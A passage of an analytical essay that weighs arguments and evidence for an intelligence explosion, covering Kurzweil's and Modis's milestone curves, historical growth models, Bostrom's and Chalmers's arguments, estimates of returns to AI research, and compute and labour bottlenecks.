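In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil extended the claim to all of history with charts of milestones, such as the origin of life and the printing press. A milestone's horizontal position shows how long ago it happened, and its height shows how much time passed before the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step multiplies the time by ten. The points lie close to a straight line, which runs from gaps of billions of years in the distant past to gaps of decades near the present.

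The biologist P. Z. Myers objected that Kurzweil had picked many of the events arbitrarily. Kurzweil's answer is a chart that combines 15 lists from different sources, whose milestones follow much the same line. But Theodore Modis shows in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012) that the lists are less independent than this suggests. Modis, a physicist who works as a forecaster, had gathered the data for his own research. One list consisted of his own guesses, another came without dates, so he added them himself, and a third was an assignment that a biology professor had posted for his class.

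Logarithmic axes also make the line look straighter than it is. On a scale that covers ten powers of ten, a gap twice as long as the line predicts appears only 3 per cent of the chart's height above the line. No point can lie above the diagonal, because the gap after a milestone can't be longer than the time since it happened. Still, the axes don't create acceleration, because milestones that came every hundred years would form a horizontal line.

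But memory could create the slope. Suppose people remember one great event from 1,000 years ago, another from 500 years ago, then 250, 125 and so on, because they have forgotten most of the older ones. Each gap is half the time since the event, so the points form a straight sloping line even if history never sped up. The halving can go on for ever without reaching the present, so the line implies infinitely many events just before today. Someone in the year 1500 with the same kind of memory would have found a singularity in 1500. Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired* magazine, argued in 2006 that such a chart always places the singularity near the time when someone draws it.

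Kurzweil's dates therefore need another source. According to Kelly's blog, The Technium, Kurzweil calculated a date of about 2040 from a very crude comparison between the processing power of neurons and transistors. That calculation avoids the problem with the chart, but it assumes that enough processing power will produce intelligence.

### Modis's missing milestones

Modis thinks that Kurzweil has mistaken a logistic curve for an exponential one. A logistic curve, or S-curve, begins like an exponential but slows down as it approaches a ceiling. To compare the two, he assigned each milestone an amount of change:

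change = importance / time until the next milestone.

He treated all 28 milestones on his list as equally important, so a milestone counted as a bigger change if the next one followed sooner. He then fitted both kinds of curve and used them to predict when the next five milestones would happen.

| Milestone | Exponential forecast | Logistic forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 2009 | 2033 |
| 30 | 2015 | 2078 |
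| 31 | 2018 | 2146 |
| 32 | 2020 | 2270 |
| 33 | 2021 | 2515 |

The change grows exponentially from one milestone to the next. Each gap between milestones is about half as long as the one before, so in calendar time the growth is hyperbolic and reaches infinity by about 2023.

*Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (Modis, 2024), first published in 2022, reported that none of the five had appeared. This is strong evidence against the exponential forecast in the table. It is weaker evidence against Kurzweil, who predicts a singularity in 2045, especially since Modis had warned that his own method could easily be wrong by more than 20 years.

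Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, now counts AI as a milestone comparable to the Internet and dates it to 2023, ten years earlier than his logistic model had forecast. The logistic forecast was for no milestones by 2023, and the exponential forecast was for at least five. One milestone is still much closer to the logistic forecast, although that forecast erred in the direction of Kurzweil's view.

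Modis's new list covers only human history and draws partly on suggestions from ChatGPT, which he checked and edited. The last five gaps between its milestones are 287, 103, 46, 46 and 28 years, the last being the shortest so far. In *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, Modis (2026) nevertheless thinks that change may be at its peak, and he expects the next milestone around 2050. His data can't yet show a peak, because the amount of change never falls across the 13 earlier milestones, and the amount that AI brings depends on how long the next milestone takes to arrive. The downward half of his curve is entirely a forecast, and an equally important milestone in the 2030s would count strongly against it.

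### The population that should have become infinite

A curve can fit the past much better than Kurzweil's chart does and still fail. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published the model that sent world population to infinity in 2026. They fitted estimates that went back about two thousand years with the formula

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99,

where N is the number of people and t is the year. This growth is hyperbolic. The yearly percentage increase is 99 divided by the number of years left, which gives 1 per cent in 1928, 2 per cent in 1977 and 10 per cent in 2017. Von Foerster's reasoning was that people cooperate, so a larger population is better at overcoming the natural limits on its growth.

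| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.9 |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 |

For some years the formula seemed to underestimate population growth, because the real population in 1975 was higher than it predicted. But the growth rate had already peaked in the 1960s, at a little over 2 per cent a year, and it is now below 1 per cent. Women had about five children each on average in the 1960s, and they now have just over two. As child deaths fell and more women gained schooling and contraception, families chose to have fewer children.

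The formula would have failed even without that choice, since women cannot have enough children for a population to grow by 10 per cent a year. No one could have found that limit in two thousand years of population figures, but anyone who considered how populations grow could have seen it. The predicted date, Friday 13 November 2026, was not entirely serious, since it was also von Foerster's 115th birthday.

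### Is economic growth speeding up?

Some economists think population growth and technology once drove each other in a similar loop. In a model that Michael Kremer published in 1993, more people have more ideas, better technology produces more food, and more food supports more people. Then families became smaller, and more food no longer led to more people. If machines could do people's work, including research, companies could use their output to build more machine workers, and the loop could start again.

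Robin Hanson describes the history of growth as a series of exponential stages. By his estimates, the world economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people lived by hunting, every 900 years after the invention of farming, and every 15 years after the Industrial Revolution. Growth became nearly 280 times as fast at the first transition and 60 times as fast at the second. Another jump as large as the first would make the economy double every three weeks, and one as large as the second would make it double every three months. Hanson thinks machine intelligence could cause such a jump. But two earlier transitions are very little evidence for a third, and they don't show that AI would cause it.

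In 2020 David Roodman, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, fitted a single curve instead. Leaving out the random shocks in his model, it is

dY/dt = sY^(1+B) + δY,

where Y is world output and s, B and δ are constants. With s positive, growth is exponential if B is zero and hyperbolic if B is greater than zero. Roodman used estimates of world output from 10,000 BC to 2019. They gave a B well above zero and a median date of 2047 for infinity.

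Roodman didn't believe that output would become infinite. He took the result as a sign that the world economy may be unstable over the long run, and when he added natural resources to the model, the modelled economy could also collapse. Growth in recent decades was slower than the model predicted. In the same year, Ben Garfinkel objected that the figures for early history are mostly guesswork, so they cannot show whether growth accelerated smoothly or jumped at the Industrial Revolution.

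Robert Gordon's evidence points away from a singularity. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), he measured growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that increases in labour and capital do not explain. In the United States, it averaged about 1.9 per cent a year from 1920 to 1970 but only 0.4 per cent from 2004 to 2014, after a brief revival around the time the Internet spread. Gordon argues that electricity, running water and cars brought improvements that could happen only once. Another possible reason for the slowdown is that each new idea now takes more researchers to find.

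Gordon's figures are good evidence that four decades of better computers did not produce runaway growth. They are weaker evidence about machines that can do research themselves, because the computers of those decades could not. Gordon has a bet with the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who expects American output per hour to grow by more than 1.8 per cent a year on average in the 2020s. Even if Brynjolfsson wins, growth could still be well below the 2.8 per cent a year that Gordon reports for 1920 to 1970.

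In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, circulated in 2015 and published in 2021, William Nordhaus looked for early signs of runaway growth. He argued that growth could accelerate without limit if computers and other capital could replace labour easily enough. Signs of this would include accelerating productivity growth and a rising share of income going to the owners of capital. Most of his tests were negative. Capital's share of income had risen, and computers and software made up a growing part of all capital, but he calculated that on those trends a singularity would be many decades away.

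His data predate ChatGPT. Companies have since spent heavily on computing for AI, so computing's growing share of capital would probably be clearer today, but world output still grows by only about 3 per cent a year. The tests are best at detecting a gradual approach to a singularity. An intelligence explosion that began inside a few AI companies could make some progress before it had much effect on national statistics.

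### Where does the S-curve bend?

A common reply to Kurzweil is that every exponential eventually becomes an S-curve. *Technological forecasting*, an overview on the AI Alignment Forum, makes this point but adds that the early part of a logistic curve looks just like an exponential. The formula for the logistic curve is

X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−a(t − t₀))),

where M is the ceiling, a sets the steepness and t₀ is the date at which growth is halfway to the ceiling. When X has reached 1 per cent of the ceiling, the matching exponential is only 1 per cent higher. At 13 per cent of the ceiling, it is 15 per cent higher. If measurements fit an exponential to within 1 per cent, the ceiling is therefore at least about 100 times the present level, but it could equally be a million times higher.

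Modis tries to estimate the ceiling from what Kurzweil calls the "knee of the curve". The Kurzweil Library's *The Six Epochs* (2005), the first chapter of Kurzweil's book, defines this as the stage when an exponential trend becomes noticeable, shortly before it turns explosive. An exponential curve has no knee, because stretching the vertical axis moves the apparent bend to an earlier date. Modis therefore places the knee where growth begins to affect society seriously. In his examples of oil, transistors and population, this happened at 7 to 13 per cent of the ceiling, so he concludes that no more than about 14-fold growth remains after the knee. But he had to estimate the ceiling for transistors before he could calculate that percentage, and a technology might transform society long before it reaches a tenth of its potential.

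His own record shows how hard it is to predict when growth will level off. Using data up to 1988, he correctly predicted that AIDS would level off in the 1990s at a little over 2 per cent of American deaths. But in 2012 he expected the number of transistors on a processor to grow at most eightfold before levelling off. Apple's M3 Max of 2023 had 92 billion, about 30 times as many as the Intel chip that was forthcoming when he wrote. He also thought that Internet use in the United States had reached its ceiling at 72 per cent of the population, but it is now above 90 per cent.

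Sceptics who predict that growth will follow an S-curve have to explain what will stop it and roughly when, just as believers have to explain what will keep it going. The rapid rise in AI test scores since 2024 does not settle the question. Thousands of years of history also cannot show whether machines doing AI research would speed it up enough to sustain an explosion, because people did all the research in those years.

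## Would a smarter machine be proportionately better at building its successor?

I. J. Good thought that an ultraintelligent machine would "unquestionably" start an intelligence explosion. But a machine could be better than people at designing machines and still produce smaller and smaller improvements. Chalmers rules this out with his proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

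Suppose people build a machine 10 per cent more intelligent than themselves. The thesis implies that it is at least 10 per cent better than they are at designing machines, so it can build one at least 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, and so on. After 73 generations, intelligence has grown at least a thousandfold. But if each gain is only nine tenths as large as the last (10 per cent, then 9, then 8.1), every generation still improves on the one before, but intelligence never reaches three times its starting level.

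### Turing and the average person

Chalmers defends the thesis briefly. He expects a 10 per cent increase in ability to lead to breakthroughs, and so to an increase of more than 10 per cent in the next generation. His evidence is that a relatively small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person led to a large difference in what they designed, since Turing designed a computer and the average person designed "nothing of importance".

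Thorstad objects that this is a single example from the beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available. A sceptic can agree that the thesis was true then but deny that it will stay true through a long series of improvements.

He also objects that Chalmers switches from intelligence to design ability. Some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers. Chalmers avoids this problem in a version of his argument that does not mention intelligence. But then the Turing example would have to show that Turing's machines were good designers, and it is not obvious that they could design anything. Turing's achievement also suggests that his design ability was far above average, not slightly above it.

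These objections succeed against the example, but they leave open whether the thesis is true. Settling that would require measuring how much research improves when researchers are better, and how quickly the remaining problems get harder.

### Bostrom's ratio

Bostrom separated these two effects in his book *Superintelligence* (2014):

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance.

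Optimization power is the design effort that goes into improving a system, adjusted for the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to add one unit of intelligence.

His best-known example begins with people who apply constant effort to a system whose capacity doubles every 18 months. Each doubling adds twice as much as the last, so recalcitrance must be falling in inverse proportion to the system's intelligence, I. Eventually the system contributes as much to its own design as people do, and from then on its contribution grows in proportion to I. If I is 1 at that moment, the model is

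dI/dt = k × (1 + I) × I,

where t is the time in months and k is 0.0385, the monthly growth rate that produces a doubling in 18 months. The factor 1 + I is the combined effort of the people and the machine. The final I comes from dividing by a recalcitrance of 1/I.

Intelligence then becomes infinite at 18 months. The table shows what happens in the model if only the behaviour of recalcitrance changes.

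| Recalcitrance as intelligence grows | First doubling | Thousandfold growth |
|---|---|---|
| Falls as 1/I (Bostrom's example) | 7.5 months | just under 18 months |
| Stays constant | 10.5 months | about 13 years |
| Rises in proportion to I | 15.4 months | over 2,000 years |

The explosion therefore depends mainly on the assumption that recalcitrance keeps falling. Thorstad examines five reasons Bostrom gives for expecting it to be low. Three describe plausible improvements. Engineers could simplify the first brain emulation or emulate other people's brains, they could train a system on something as large as the Library of Congress, and they could run it on better hardware. Thorstad accepts this but sees no reason to think such improvements would continue until superintelligence. Bostrom concedes that improvements to emulations may soon bring diminishing returns.

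The other two reasons are that only a single software insight might be missing, and that a system might start to improve quickly once its general reasoning becomes good enough. Thorstad replies that these suggestions restate the singularity hypothesis without offering evidence for it.

The history of language models partly supports both men. Training on a large part of the written record made AI systems much more capable, as Bostrom's library example suggests. It did not make them superintelligent, and a company can add the same texts to its training data only once.

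### How much evidence does the claim need?

Thorstad puts the burden of proof on those who believe intelligence will undergo prolonged exponential or hyperbolic growth. He considers this claim extraordinary, meaning that it is improbable before anyone looks at the specific evidence. In his view, believers would need many excellent reasons to make it credible, and showing that such growth is physically possible would not be enough.

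This demand is reasonable for the claim that growth will continue until machines are as far beyond us as we are beyond mice. It is less reasonable for the claim that growth will accelerate at all, which depends on whether better machines speed up research more than harder problems slow it down. Neither answer is extraordinary, and past technologies are a limited guide because none of them could do research.

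### Ideas that get harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back. The first fish are easy to catch because they live near the surface and bite at anything. The rest are warier and live deeper, so each catch takes longer.

He gives examples from several industries. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s, they approved fewer than one. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by over 60 per cent, but growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent.

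His main example is Moore's law. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* calls it perhaps the most compelling evidence that ideas are getting harder to find. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years, a steady growth rate of 35 per cent a year. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) calculated that keeping up this pace took more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. The productivity of semiconductor research, measured as the growth rate divided by the number of researchers, had therefore fallen by a factor of about 18.

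The OECD explains that Bloom and colleagues calculate these figures by dividing total research spending by the wage of a scientist. This gives the number of scientists the money could have hired, not an actual headcount. The figures therefore also reflect spending on equipment, which matters in an industry with such expensive machines.

Thorstad uses this result against Bostrom, who assumed that capacity doubled every 18 months under roughly constant effort and said this was roughly in line with Moore's law and advances in software. Thorstad is right that the effort was not constant, but his further conclusion that the recalcitrance of hardware rose does not follow. Recalcitrance is the effort needed for a fixed amount of improvement, such as another million transistors on a chip. The eighteen-fold increase is in the effort needed to double the number of transistors. That number doubled about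 21 times over those four decades, so the last doubling added roughly a million times as many transistors as the first, for 18 times the effort. The effort per added transistor therefore fell enormously, much as Bostrom assumed.

Thorstad's objection to Bostrom therefore has to rest on his other claim, that intelligence rises much more slowly than the number of transistors.

Machines, like people, will find new ideas harder to come by as research advances. Thorstad grants that machines can absorb a large body of knowledge more easily than people, which removes one cause of falling productivity. But the main cause is that the easy discoveries are made first, whoever does the research. This argument is convincing, and many models of an intelligence explosion already include the effect. Their defenders argue that the number and skill of researchers could grow faster than ideas become harder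 to find.

### Exponential inputs and linear gains

Thorstad's evidence that intelligence lags behind hardware comes from a 2022 study by Neil Thompson, Shuning Ge and Gabriel Manso. They looked at chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the search for underground oil. In each field, the computing power used grew exponentially over time, but performance improved only linearly.

Thorstad adds that the number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent. He finds this implausible and asks anyone who believes it to explain what kind of intelligence they mean.

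Walsh points out that the same growth can be exponential on one scale and linear on another, which weakens some of this evidence. In chess and Go, the difference between two players' Elo ratings predicts their results. A player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to score about ten times as much as the opponent, and a player rated 800 points above, about a hundred times as much. If a program's rating rises linearly, its odds against a fixed opponent therefore improve exponentially.

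Weather forecasting is a better example for Thorstad, because an extra day of warning is about as valuable as it seems, and chaos makes each additional day much harder to forecast. On some problems, enormous increases in computing power bring only modest gains.

Thorstad invited his opponents to name a plausible measure of performance that had grown exponentially. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, published one in 2025. It measured the length of the software tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. This length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, so it more than tripled each year. But performance still grew more slowly than the computing power used to train leading models, which grew four- to fivefold a year.

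Even that comparison does not settle the dispute. The feedback loop depends on how much additional research a better model makes possible, and a model that can complete tasks twice as long may not be twice as useful to a laboratory.

### When does growth feed itself?

Economists who study innovation combine these effects in one equation. Let A be the level of AI software, measured by how much it can do with the same hardware, and let R be the research effort that goes into improving it. Then

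growth rate of A = R^a × A^(−b),

apart from a constant that sets the pace. The number a is a measure of how strongly progress responds to effort, and b is a measure of how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves.

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research, and that research effort rises in proportion to the level of software. Replacing R with A gives

growth rate of A = A^a × A^(−b) = A^(a − b).

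Growth speeds up as the software improves if a is larger than b, slows down if a is smaller, and is exponential if they are equal. The returns to research, r, are equal to a/b, so growth accelerates when r is above 1. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) write that for growth to accelerate, self-improvement has to outpace the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas.

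The table takes b as 1 and assumes that the first doubling of A takes 12 months.

| | a = 0.7 | a = 1 | a = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second doubling | 14.8 months | 12 months | 10.4 months |
| Third doubling | 18.2 months | 12 months | 9.1 months |
| Tenth doubling | 78 months | 12 months | 3.4 months |
| All ten doublings | about 30 years | 10 years | just under 6 years |

Ideas get harder to find at the same rate in every column. Because b is 1, each doubling of A would halve the growth rate if research effort stayed the same. But each doubling of A also doubles research effort. When a is 1.2, the extra effort multiplies the growth rate by 2^1.2, or about 2.3, which more than makes up for the halving. Each doubling then takes 0.87 times as long as the last, and the infinite series of doublings ends within about 93 months. When a is 0.7, the extra effort multiplies the growth rate by only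 about 1.6, so each doubling takes 1.23 times as long as the last.

Evidence that ideas are getting harder to find shows that b is above zero. Growth still accelerates if a is larger than b, so this evidence does not by itself count against an explosion.

Bostrom's three cases also fit this equation if a is 1 and people's contribution is left out. In his case of falling recalcitrance, b is 0, so a given effort always produces the same percentage improvement. If recalcitrance is constant, b is 1. If it rises in proportion to intelligence, b is 2 and r is one half.

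The equation treats improvement as continuous, but AI companies improve their models in rounds. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) calls the time each round takes the generation time. He shows that growth cannot reach infinity at a finite date unless this time falls rapidly towards zero. If every round takes at least three months, there can be at most 20 rounds in five years. Ord's argument therefore counts against Bostrom's figure of 18 months to infinity, but growth could still be faster than exponential if each round brought a larger percentage gain than the one before.

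### Estimates of r

When software and research effort both grow steadily, r is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of effort, so r can be estimated from years when people did the research.

Moore's law is Thorstad's prime example of falling productivity, yet its r is far above the threshold. Transistor numbers doubled about 21 times while research effort grew eighteen-fold, or a little over four doublings, so r for chips was about 5. Chip progress produced no explosion because chips did not do the research, and doubling the transistors on a chip did not double the number of engineers. For the American economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues found that ideas became harder to find much faster, and their estimate implies an r of only about 0.3.

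AI software should resemble other software more than it resembles chips or the whole economy. In a 2024 survey of methods for estimating how effort produces ideas, Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho used the chess program Stockfish as a case study, because it has an unusually detailed public record of its programmers' experiments. They found an r of about 0.8, so a Stockfish that did its own programming would improve more and more slowly. Related estimates for other kinds of software, including image recognition, are above 1 but much less certain.

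In a 2025 analysis published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden estimated that r would probably be between 0.4 and 3.6 when AI systems take over the research, with a central estimate of about 1.2. They assumed that r would then fall as software approached its limits. They put the chance of more than three years of AI progress in under a year at about 60 per cent, and the chance of more than ten years' progress at about 20 per cent. These probabilities are partly judgements, because the range for r includes both rapid acceleration and a quick slowdown.

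*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates r at about 1, assuming that AI software efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year. This estimate is at the threshold, so a small error in either figure could move r above or below it.

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas are more sceptical. According to Noah Smith's blog Noahpinion, they found in 2026 that AI progress had accelerated but that each unit of progress had required more research spending than the last. They also estimated a model of recursive self-improvement and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an intelligence explosion less likely.

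Their conclusion is reasonable, since a higher b means a lower r, but the rising effort needed for progress doesn't show that r is below 1. Even if r were 1.2, each doubling of software would need more effort than the last. This would stop an explosion only if the effort needed grew faster than the supply of research.

### Why the estimates disagree

Much of the disagreement is about how fast AI software has improved. Researchers usually measure this by how much less computing power a model needs each year to reach a given standard. Cunningham and colleagues collect several estimates. The table shows the value of r that each would imply if research effort tripled every year.

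| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Initial training of small models | 1.5 times | 0.4 |
| Initial training of the largest models | 2.5 times | 0.8 |
| Initial training, the estimate Cunningham and colleagues use | 3 times | 1.0 |
| All stages of development, 2025 estimate | 3.5 times | 1.1 |
| All stages of development, 2026 estimate | 10 times | 2.1 |

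Estimates that cover only initial training, the stage in which a model learns from text, miss part of the progress. But some new methods save much more computing power in large models than in small ones. If companies could not keep building larger models, they might gain less from such methods, and estimates from years of rapid expansion would be too high for a software-only explosion.

Research effort is just as hard to measure. The total staff of leading AI companies has grown two- to threefold a year, while the number of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold. If software efficiency triples each year, r is 1.6 when effort is measured by staff that doubles every year, and about 0.9 when it is measured by chips. The best measure would weight people, experiments and the work of AI systems by how much companies spend on each, but companies have not published those figures.

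The combination is also changing. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. This suggests that effort is now growing faster than staff numbers, which would imply a lower r for the same rate of progress. Cunningham and colleagues leave this out of their estimate because they think such spending was still a small part of the total.

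These difficulties make any precise value of r hard to defend. The evidence does not support Thorstad's view that it should be uncontroversial that the singularity hypothesis is false, at least for the start of accelerating growth. It also does not support Chalmers's claim that proportionate gains will "always" follow.

### Does better software bring proportionately more research?

An r above 1 is enough for acceleration only if research effort rises in proportion to the level of software, A. That is a strong assumption, and Thorstad's point about modest gains from large inputs is most useful here. If effort instead grows as A^c, with c below 1, growth accelerates only if c × r is above 1. If c is 0.5, for example, r has to be above 2.

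Cunningham and colleagues estimate this missing link with the Epoch Capabilities Index. Doubling the efficiency of AI software raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. When r is 1, growth can sustain its own acceleration only if each point makes AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. From reports of how much AI helps engineers, they calculate that each point has added about 9 per cent since coding agents appeared. Doubling software efficiency therefore makes research only about 1.5 times as productive, rather than the required 2 times, so c is about 0.6.

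Cunningham and colleagues describe this as a rough calculation, and the 9 per cent is its weakest part. Technical workers in a METR survey thought AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic reported a roughly fourfold gain with its model Claude Mythos Preview. Both figures are people's own impressions, and someone who writes code four times as fast does not necessarily make discoveries four times as fast. Cunningham and colleagues also think the contribution of each point has been rising, so they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

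The result also depends on r. If software efficiency has grown tenfold a year, r is 2.1 and c × r is about 1.2, so the condition is already met. If r is 0.4, the feedback loop would have to be more than four times as strong to meet it. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), the futurist Ramez Naam estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong, because he sees diminishing returns at every step from better AI to more research and back.

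In a second essay, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), Naam looks at one of these steps. If software becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. He reports experiments in which adding agents helped a group solve many problems faster but added less and less to what the group could solve. If that is also true of AI research, a million copies of an AI system provide much less than a million times the useful effort of one. This is a good reason to doubt models that measure research effort by the number of copies. However, better software can also make each copy a better researcher, and experiments that only vary the number of agents cannot measure that.

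The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects each AI researcher to become much better. Noahpinion quotes his argument that AI research resembles mathematics, because researchers can check the results and models can practise thousands of times. In such fields, he says, AI went from worse than most people to better than the best within a few years. The comparison is plausible for writing code that runs faster, which a computer can test in minutes, but weaker for a new way of training large models, since a test may take weeks and cost millions of dollars.

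Patel also estimates that an automated researcher would do about 50 times as much work a week as a person, because it would work ten times as fast and never stop. This would be a single jump in effort, so it would not change r or c. Such jumps make measurements of faster progress hard to interpret. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* quotes METR's finding that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as before. That increase could reflect a single jump or the start of continuing acceleration.

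A single jump in research effort could still speed up progress a great deal. Suppose that a is 0.7 and b is 1, so that growth slows over time, and that automation multiplies research effort by 50. Progress immediately becomes about 15 times as fast, and a doubling that would have taken 12 months takes about three and a half weeks. Each later doubling takes 1.23 times as long as the last, but 13 doublings, an improvement of more than 8,000-fold, would still take only about four years instead of 60. That is fast enough for Chalmers's "soon after", even though r is well below 1. However, the calculation assumes that 50 times as much work by automated researchers counts as 50 times as much research effort, even if they have no more chips for their experiments than people had.

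## What could slow self-improvement even if research pays off?

Fifty times as much research labour would produce fifty times as much research only if nothing else ran short. Automated researchers would still need chips to test their ideas, electricity to run the chips and, for now, people to approve their plans. A shortage of any of these could slow self-improvement even if r, the returns to research, is well above 1. Thorstad distinguishes such bottlenecks from the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, and argues that a single bottleneck is enough to slow growth.

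### Amdahl's law

In 1967 Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, explained why extra processors often speed up a program less than people hope. Suppose that a job takes one unit of time, and that a share p of this time goes to steps that can become s times as fast. Those steps now take p/s, while the rest still take 1 − p. The whole job therefore speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

If nine tenths of the work becomes ten times as fast, the whole job becomes 1/(0.1 + 0.09), or about 5.3, times as fast. Even if those nine tenths become instantaneous, the job becomes only 1/0.1, or 10, times as fast.

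The table applies this to an AI project with invented figures, in days.

| Step | People do everything | AI writes the code | AI also plans experiments and makes most decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 40 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Running experiments | 30 | 30 | 6 |
| Final training run | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Human decisions | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Total | 100 | 60.8 | 27.8 |

If coding becomes 50 times as fast, the whole project becomes only 1.6 times as fast. In the last column, better planning also cuts the experiments to a fifth and people make few decisions, but the project is only 3.6 times as fast. The training run's share of the project's time rises from a fifth to nearly three quarters.

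The formula is correct, but it assumes that the steps happen one after another and that the plan stays fixed. A company can run many projects at once, or improve an existing model instead of training a new one. Even a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into a year.

The share of work that AI can do may also keep rising. Tadepalli estimates that each time the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles, AI takes over about 60 per cent of the research work that still needs people. If people start with 10 per cent of the work, their share falls to 4 per cent and then to 1.6 per cent, and Amdahl's limit rises from 10 to 25 and then to about 60. In Tadepalli's model, an intelligence explosion is therefore possible even if people always do some of the work, as long as their share shrinks fast enough. But the estimate assumes that research has the same mix of long and short tasks as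 METR's tests, and it covers only labour, not time spent waiting for chips.

### Weak links in the economy

Economists make a similar argument about whole economies. In 1967 William Baumol observed that industries whose productivity grows quickly, such as farming, often shrink as a share of the economy, while slower ones expand. A string quartet takes as many players and minutes to perform as it did in Schubert's day, so concerts become expensive compared with food.

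Aghion, Jones and Jones (2018) conclude in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* that growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* quotes their warning that this dependence can prevent explosive growth even when AI automates the production of ideas.

Software, for example, makes up about 2 per cent of American GDP. In a typical model of this kind, an unlimited supply of free software would make the country only about 2 per cent richer, because everything else would be as scarce as before. This is a good argument against expecting cheap code alone to transform the economy, but a weaker one against the singularity hypothesis, in which software also takes over work that people do now.

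Jones and Tonetti (*Past Automation and Future A.I.*, 2026) use the term "weak links" for tasks that hold everything else back. They find that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs, so the main benefit of automation is that it moves tasks to machines, which improve quickly. Jones (*A.I. and Our Economic Future*, 2026) argues that growth will accelerate only after automation has removed the vast majority of the weak links.

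A growth explosion could take a long time to arrive. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) cites a projection from Jones and Tonetti's paper that output will be 4 per cent higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might be detectable some time after 2100. In their fastest scenario, the economy is growing by 13 per cent a year by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). The blogger expects at least 30 per cent, mainly because he thinks automation will come sooner.

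An AI laboratory has far fewer weak links than an economy. Building houses and nursing the sick take physical work, but AI researchers write software and test it on computers. Weak links could therefore hold back GDP for decades without holding back AI research for nearly as long. The laboratory's weak link is more likely to be computing power.

### Can thinking replace computing power?

A company that is short of chips could plan its experiments more carefully or test ideas on smaller models. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. If researchers become 1 per cent more expensive relative to computing, companies use σ per cent more computing per researcher. The two inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. When σ is 0, research needs them in fixed proportions, much as a taxi firm needs one driver for each car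 on the road.

The usual formula for research effort, F, with equal weight on computing K and labour L, is

F = (½K^q + ½L^q)^(1/q), where q = (σ − 1)/σ.

If σ is 1, the formula becomes F = √(KL). The table shows how much research effort grows if labour increases while computing stays fixed. Both start at 1.

| σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
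| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.89 | 2.9 | 15 | about 270 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | about 330 | no limit |

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure σ in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, and looked at how each company's mix of computing and staff changed with the relative prices of the two. They estimated σ at 2.58. At that value, AI researchers could keep speeding up progress without any new chips.

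They then considered the possibility that ideas need testing on models close in size to the company's largest, and the estimate of σ fell to −0.10. Their model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would make extra researchers useless without extra experiments. The two results differ because computing became much cheaper relative to wages, while experiments on the largest models became more expensive.

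Neither number deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024, that it was always a third of training computing. Cunningham and colleagues cite a different estimate for the same company and year, that experiments used 90 per cent of research and development computing and final training runs used only 10 per cent. A constant error in this ratio would matter little, but if the ratio changed over time, the estimate near zero could be badly wrong.

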